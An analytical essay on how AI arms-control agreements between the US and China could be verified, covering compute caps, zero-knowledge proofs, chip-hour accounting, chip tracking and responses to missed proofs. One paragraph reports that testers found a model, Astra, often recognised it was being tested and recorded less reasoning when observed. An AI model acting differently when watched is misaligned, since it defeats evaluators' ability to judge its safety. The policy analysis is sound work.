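Older arms treaties often banned objects that inspectors could measure. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which had the same first stage, so inspectors told them apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026) points out that AI has no comparable signal, because nothing visible in a model's weights or code shows whether it will escalate a conflict.

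Negotiators therefore have to choose something a program can measure and hope it corresponds to the danger. Baker and colleagues show how negotiators might translate several aims into rules on models, data and code. For example, they could limit the weapons data in a model's training to keep it out of military use, though a small model that escapes the limit may be enough for a narrow military task. Baker and colleagues treat the choice of effective rules as a separate, unsolved problem.

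A cap on training computation is the easiest of these rules to verify, but it weakens as algorithms improve. Suppose two states agree to train no model with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given ability every year. After three years, a developer could reach the level the states wanted to prevent with 1.25 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, an eighth of the cap, and its proofs of compliance would all be valid. The states could lower the cap every year, but it would then apply to more and more ordinary work. Baker and colleagues conclude that a fixed limit on computation or capability probably cannot hold indefinitely. They argue that verification can be used to monitor the most advanced models while others prepare defences.

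The wording of the cap also leaves gaps. If it applies to each run, a developer can train a model with 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, then start a second run of the same size from the finished weights. Each run is within the cap, but the resulting model has had 1.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations of training. The parties can close this gap by requiring every proof to include the total from the run that produced the starting weights. They would then have to decide whether a small model trained on a large model's answers must count the large model's total, and whether to count reinforcement learning or the computation a model uses to think before it answers. Scher and Thiergart use a cap on the first phase of training as their example, but say agreements may later have to cover these other uses.

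Test scores are closer to what the parties care about, but a model can also pass a test without being safe. According to Rodriguez, researchers who tested OpenAI's Astra before its release found that it recognized about half the time that it was being tested. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that somebody was reading it. The researchers informed OpenAI that they could not determine whether the model was safe. A zero-knowledge proof of Astra's scores would have confirmed the scores, but not whether the model was safe.

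Legal terms are harder still. Suppose a treaty requires "adequate safeguards" before a company may release a powerful model. Whether a safeguard is adequate depends on who might misuse the model, how much harm they could do, what better protection would cost and what attackers have learned since the last review. An inspector or a court can weigh these things, but nobody can write a program that does so and that both sides would accept. The parties have three ways round this, each with a drawback:

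- They can replace the term with a checklist, for example that a certain filter examined every request. A developer could prove this without revealing the requests. But the filter may stop working once attackers learn to rephrase them.
- They can appoint a panel to judge each case and sign its decision. The developer then proves that it has a valid signature for the committed model, and each side has to trust the panel.
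- They can keep the vague term and argue about cases as they arise, in which case there is nothing to prove.

Vague language may also make an agreement possible, because each government can read it in its own way. Turning that language into equations would reveal the disagreement before anyone signed.

Translating the Shenzhen pledge this way could take a lot of work. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the pledge will work. Bessent's account of it refers to "major military actions", so the parties would have to define which actions are major and what counts as human involvement. A weapons system could require an officer's digital signature before each strike, and a state could prove that every strike in its log had one. But the log would look the same if the officer had ten seconds to approve a hundred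 targets chosen by the machine. Neither country is likely to let the other install the sensors needed to check whether the log is complete.

### Why "we trained nothing else" does not follow

Suppose the parties have agreed on a good rule, and a developer has committed to the records of three training runs and proved that each obeys it. The other side also wants to know that the developer did not do a fourth run.

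A developer that declares three models could also have trained a fourth in a building that nobody else knows about. If it trained the three declared models in the same way regardless, the committed records and the witnesses would be identical whether or not the fourth exists. The developer could therefore give exactly the same proofs in either case, and a verifier who sees only these proofs could not tell which case is real. Better cryptography cannot change this, because the proven statements concern only the declared runs and are true in both cases.

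Verifying a claim that something did not happen requires a fixed total from outside the developer's records. The running numbers inside a DNA synthesizer provide this total for a single machine. For AI, the natural total is time on AI chips.

Baker and colleagues, in their working paper for RAND, organise verification around this idea. They divide the problem into four tasks:

- confirm that the declared computing happened as declared;
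- confirm that it obeyed the rules;
- confirm that the declared data centres did no other large-scale work;
- confirm that there are no undeclared data centres or large scattered collections of chips.

If all four succeed, no large violation can go undetected. "Large" here means that it would take thousands of advanced chips several months, so the scheme does not aim to catch small projects.

Zero-knowledge proofs are most useful for the first two tasks, which limits how much they can improve the whole scheme. Baker and colleagues point out that a sensible cheat exploits whichever task the verifier does worst. If a verifier would catch a false declaration 90 per cent of the time but a hidden data centre only 30 per cent of the time, the cheat builds the hidden data centre. Raising the detection rate for false declarations to 99.9999 per cent would not change the cheat's chance of success.

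### Counting hours and chips

The check on declared data centres compares the chip-hours available with the chip-hours used by declared runs. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, or 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the developer proves that its declared runs used 6.9 million, 300,000 are unexplained. If each chip performs at most 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second and training achieves 40 per cent of that, the unexplained hours are enough for about 4.3 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations. A developer that used this many unexplained hours every month could complete a forbidden run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, but it would take almost two years.

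The developer would do better to exaggerate how long its declared work takes. If the declared runs could achieve 50 per cent of the chips' top speed, but the developer claims a maximum of 40 per cent, it frees another 1.38 million hours of chip time a month. Using those hours at the higher speed, it could finish the forbidden run in about four months. A proof that counts only the declared operations would not reveal this, because that count is correct. The verifier needs its own estimate of how fast the work should run, or measurements of how heavily the chips are being used. Baker and colleagues list making such estimates among the unsolved research problems.

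All these calculations assume that the verifier knows how many chips exist. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory onwards, because secret data centres may be hard to find and developers can increasingly train one model across many sites. If large training runs were banned, a developer might evade the ban by splitting a run across clusters of about 5,000 chips each, so inspectors might have to monitor fairly small data centres too.

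Zero-knowledge proofs could make such tracking less intrusive. A manufacturer could commit to the serial numbers of every chip it sold, and the owners could commit to the serial numbers in each of their data centres. A proof could then show that the owners' combined lists match the manufacturer's, with no chip missing or counted twice, without revealing which chips are where. Inspectors would visit a few randomly chosen sites to compare the committed numbers with those on the chips in the racks.

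But this works only if someone other than the inspected state keeps an honest list of chip sales. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies were ordering few of the Nvidia chips they could still buy under licence, as China tried to build its own supply. A foreign manufacturer's list would cover less of China's computing as China made more of its own chips. To track those chips, the other side would need people or cameras in Chinese factories, and China could ask for the same in American ones.

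### What could be ready, and when

Scher and Thiergart wrote their review with an agreement between the United States and China in mind. They examine three aims: locating AI chips, showing that known chips are not carrying out a large training run, and checking that evaluations are genuine. They think many agreements could probably be verified even on short notice, if governments want verification badly enough to admit inspectors. The great majority of the methods they discuss still need years of research.

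Inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres to count the chips and install cameras to show that none left the building. A less intrusive method is to have chips report their location by answering signals from servers around the world. If a reply returns in 10 milliseconds, it must come from within about 1,500 kilometres of the server, since no signal travels faster than light. But a state that extracted a chip's secret key could use it to send the reply from somewhere else.

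One method considered especially promising for showing that chips are not training a large model is to limit the speed of the connections between groups of, for example, 128 chips. Chips within a group can exchange data quickly, but the group's connection to the outside is slow. That connection is fast enough for answering questions in text, but training across groups requires exchanging much more data. For a model with 405 billion weights, one full set of changes to the weights is about 810 gigabytes if each change takes two bytes. At one gigabit per second, sending it would take 1.8 hours, and 100,000 training steps would take about 20 years. The inspector would not need to see any code or check any proof. However, the developer could compress the changes or send them less often, so progress in distributed training could weaken this method.

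Scher and Thiergart also think that engineers could design and test one kind of secure processor in less than two years and attach it to existing chips. The processor would record the contents of a chip's memory and compare them with the declared work. They describe this as access "in a zero-knowledge manner", but secrecy would come from the tamper-resistant hardware, not from a cryptographic proof.

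They expect trusted execution environments to be usable for evaluations soon, but warn that even with perfect security, the science of evaluation may not be good enough to measure the properties that matter.

### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, three of which rely on equipment and three on people. Zero-knowledge proofs could make some of these layers easier for the inspected side to accept.

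| Layer | What it provides | What a zero-knowledge proof could add | What the proof cannot replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip features | Signed certificates of the work a chip did | Evidence that the certificates obey the rule, without showing them | A chip that nobody can trick into signing a lie |
| Network taps | Copies or hashes of data passing between chips | A link between this traffic and the declared run, without showing either | Honest taps on all the relevant cables |
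| Analog sensors | Readings of power use, temperature and the like | Evidence that signed readings fit the declared work | Correctly placed sensors and a good estimate of what the work should need |
| Whistleblowers | Reports from employees | Evidence that a report comes from an employee, without the name | Somebody who knows of a violation and dares to report it |
| Interviews | Employees' answers to questions | Very little | Interviewers who notice inconsistencies |
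| Intelligence | Signs of hidden sites, purchases and plans | Very little | A state's own sources |

An employee who reports a hidden training run could prove that they hold one of the 5,000 private keys issued to staff, without revealing which. This proof would extend Damgård's protocol for proving knowledge of one of two secrets. It would give the employee little protection if only six people knew about the run, since the employer could guess who reported it. It also would not show that the report is true.

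The layers that depend on people are also the most likely to uncover an undeclared data centre. Its builders would not tap its cables or commit to its records, but they would need hundreds of engineers, electricians and guards. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and interviews nearly ready for use. They are less sure how well these would work, which depends on how many people take part in the violation and how loyal they are.

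Chip features could eventually give the most precise information about what chips do, but they are harder to rely on today. Researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in the Intel and AMD security technologies that Baker and colleagues discuss, according to an Intel report they cite. If a flaw is built into the hardware, the owner may have to replace the chip. Replacing four million Nvidia H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

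Once built, each layer should be able to detect violations on its own. If each had a 50 per cent chance of catching a certain violation and their failures were independent, at least one of the six would catch it 98 per cent of the time. A zero-knowledge proof based on a chip's certificates does not count as a seventh layer in this calculation, because its failures are not independent of theirs. A cheat who extracts the chip's signing key could forge the certificates and then give a valid proof about them.

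### When a proof fails or never comes

A party that has broken the rule has no reason to send a proof that will fail. It can test the proof first, and will then say that a server crashed or that its engineers need more time. The parties will therefore mostly have to decide what to do about missing proofs, and the agreement needs a deadline for every proof. Baker and colleagues note a similar situation in nuclear inspections, where one can presume that a state that refuses to cooperate is hiding something. An agreement can also make refusal itself a violation.

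Honest developers will miss deadlines too. Suppose that 2 per cent of developers are cheating and never deliver a proof, and that faulty hardware or software makes 2 per cent of the honest ones miss the deadline. Out of 1,000 developers, 20 cheats and about 20 honest developers would miss it, so only about half of those who missed it would be cheats. If these developers had to try again and their faults were independent, on average fewer than one honest developer would miss the second deadline, and about 98 per cent of those who missed it would be cheats. A software error that affects every attempt would make this calculation wrong, so a second attempt should use different software or a jointly guarded cluster.

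This is a good reason to respond in stages. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could first ask for an explanation, then investigate, demand more intrusive checks of a particular site, require a temporary shutdown of some computers, and impose partial penalties. If the violation is serious, the other side could abandon the limit too, impose sanctions or export controls, or, in an extreme case, attack the data centre. These measures would harm both sides, so they work best when the threat alone secures compliance.

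The parties also have to establish who broke the rule. The company that broke it may have rented the computers from another company, and its government may or may not have known about the violation. Baker and colleagues propose requiring cloud companies and governments to report violations that they could reasonably be expected to notice. If a government reports a violation on its own territory, it is probably not responsible for it, and the other parties have more reason to suspect a government that fails to report one.

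The US–China incident channel could be a first step towards such reporting, although the two governments agreed to use it for accidents and attacks, not treaty violations. The technology analyst Paul Triolo says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to require their companies to report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on.

States may not use a right to demand answers from each other, even when that right is clear. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows any member to request a challenge inspection of another, but Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues note that no member has ever done so. A failure to submit a proof on time may be easier to act on, because the deadline applies to everyone and nobody has to make the first accusation. Governments would still have to decide whether to penalize a powerful rival that missed the deadline.

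### Should the tools come before the talks?

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that governments will not have the option of a credible agreement unless tools for verifying AI training exist before negotiations begin. They point out that successful treaties on nuclear and chemical materials came with inspections and declarations, whereas the Biological Weapons Convention still has no way to verify compliance. Scher and Thiergart add that good verification methods have helped bring about past agreements.

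Verification tools may also be needed at short notice. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, founders of the AI risk consultancy Gladstone AI, think a treaty has no chance because the US Senate would have to approve it. In *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, an interview by Shapira, they predict that a deadly accident will instead push Trump and Xi to make an emergency deal, and say that the United States does not yet have the technology to check whether China has stopped. The proposed training proofs would take about three years to develop even on their designers' schedule. If the Harrises are right, work on them that begins after the accident will come too late for the deal.

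Harack sees a reason to build the tools even without such an agreement, because companies could use them to show customers which model is serving them and whether it protects their data. The same system could serve business contracts, national laws and international agreements, which would spread the cost and let the parties find faults before a treaty depended on it. But customers usually want to know about declared computing, so commercial demand would do little to improve the search for undeclared computing.

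History supports the case for early tools less clearly than Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest. By their own account, the Montreal Protocol on substances that damage the ozone layer began in 1987 with reports from governments and gained a non-compliance procedure only in 1992. Nuclear inspectors began environmental sampling, which can reveal undeclared work, under an additional protocol of 1997, almost three decades after the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature. These agreements needed some credible checks at the start, but governments improved those checks later.

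People who doubt that technology is the main obstacle can cite the 1963 talks on a nuclear test ban. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had offered three. *Proving the Negative*, in War on the Rocks, describes both numbers as political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept. The talks on a complete ban failed, and the treaty signed that year left out underground tests. Better instruments would have reduced the uncertainty, but each government would still have had to decide how much to accept.

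Today's political limits may be tighter. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by VOA, thinks the modest results of the September summit may already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. According to Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification* (2026), China is also sceptical of Western verification technology and points to a 2025 dispute in which Nvidia faced criticism after US lawmakers suggested tracking AI chips and disabling them remotely. Zero-knowledge proofs have an advantage here because China could write its own verifier, but it would still have to worry about any American chip that supplied the data.

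Others fear that monitoring could expose secrets as well as violations. Inspections in 1963 could be used for spying as well as verification, and *Proving the Negative* argues that AI worsens this conflict between verification and secrecy. Better analysis can find more violations in the same power readings or network logs, but it can also extract more secrets from them. If a government protects its secrets by releasing less data, some uncertainty remains, and domestic opponents of the agreement can use that uncertainty to demand more access. Zero-knowledge proofs can ease this conflict for declared records, but they help much less with the search for undeclared ones, which requires inspectors, cameras and spies.

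Baker and colleagues share some of these concerns and also warn that verification could hinder innovation and concentrate power. A system that can switch off chips to enforce an agreement could let one government switch off another's computers in a crisis. They suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action and exempting small-scale computing from verification.

Some researchers would avoid much of this monitoring by restricting what chips can run instead of checking what each one does. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* describes a "hardwired pause", in which states stop making chips that can train advanced models and allow only chips designed to run approved ones. Older chips would gradually go out of use. The plan relies on there being few suppliers. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, and each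 one fills 20 trucks and three cargo planes. The researchers estimate that training a model far more advanced than today's best would take hundreds of thousands of chips running for months or years, which would be hard to hide.

Under a hardwired pause, states would need fewer proofs about individual training runs, but they would still have to account for old chips and inspect the factories that make new ones. Such a pause is also a much larger concession than declaring big runs or staying below a cap. A state that wants to keep training advanced models, as both the United States and China do today, would have no reason to accept it.
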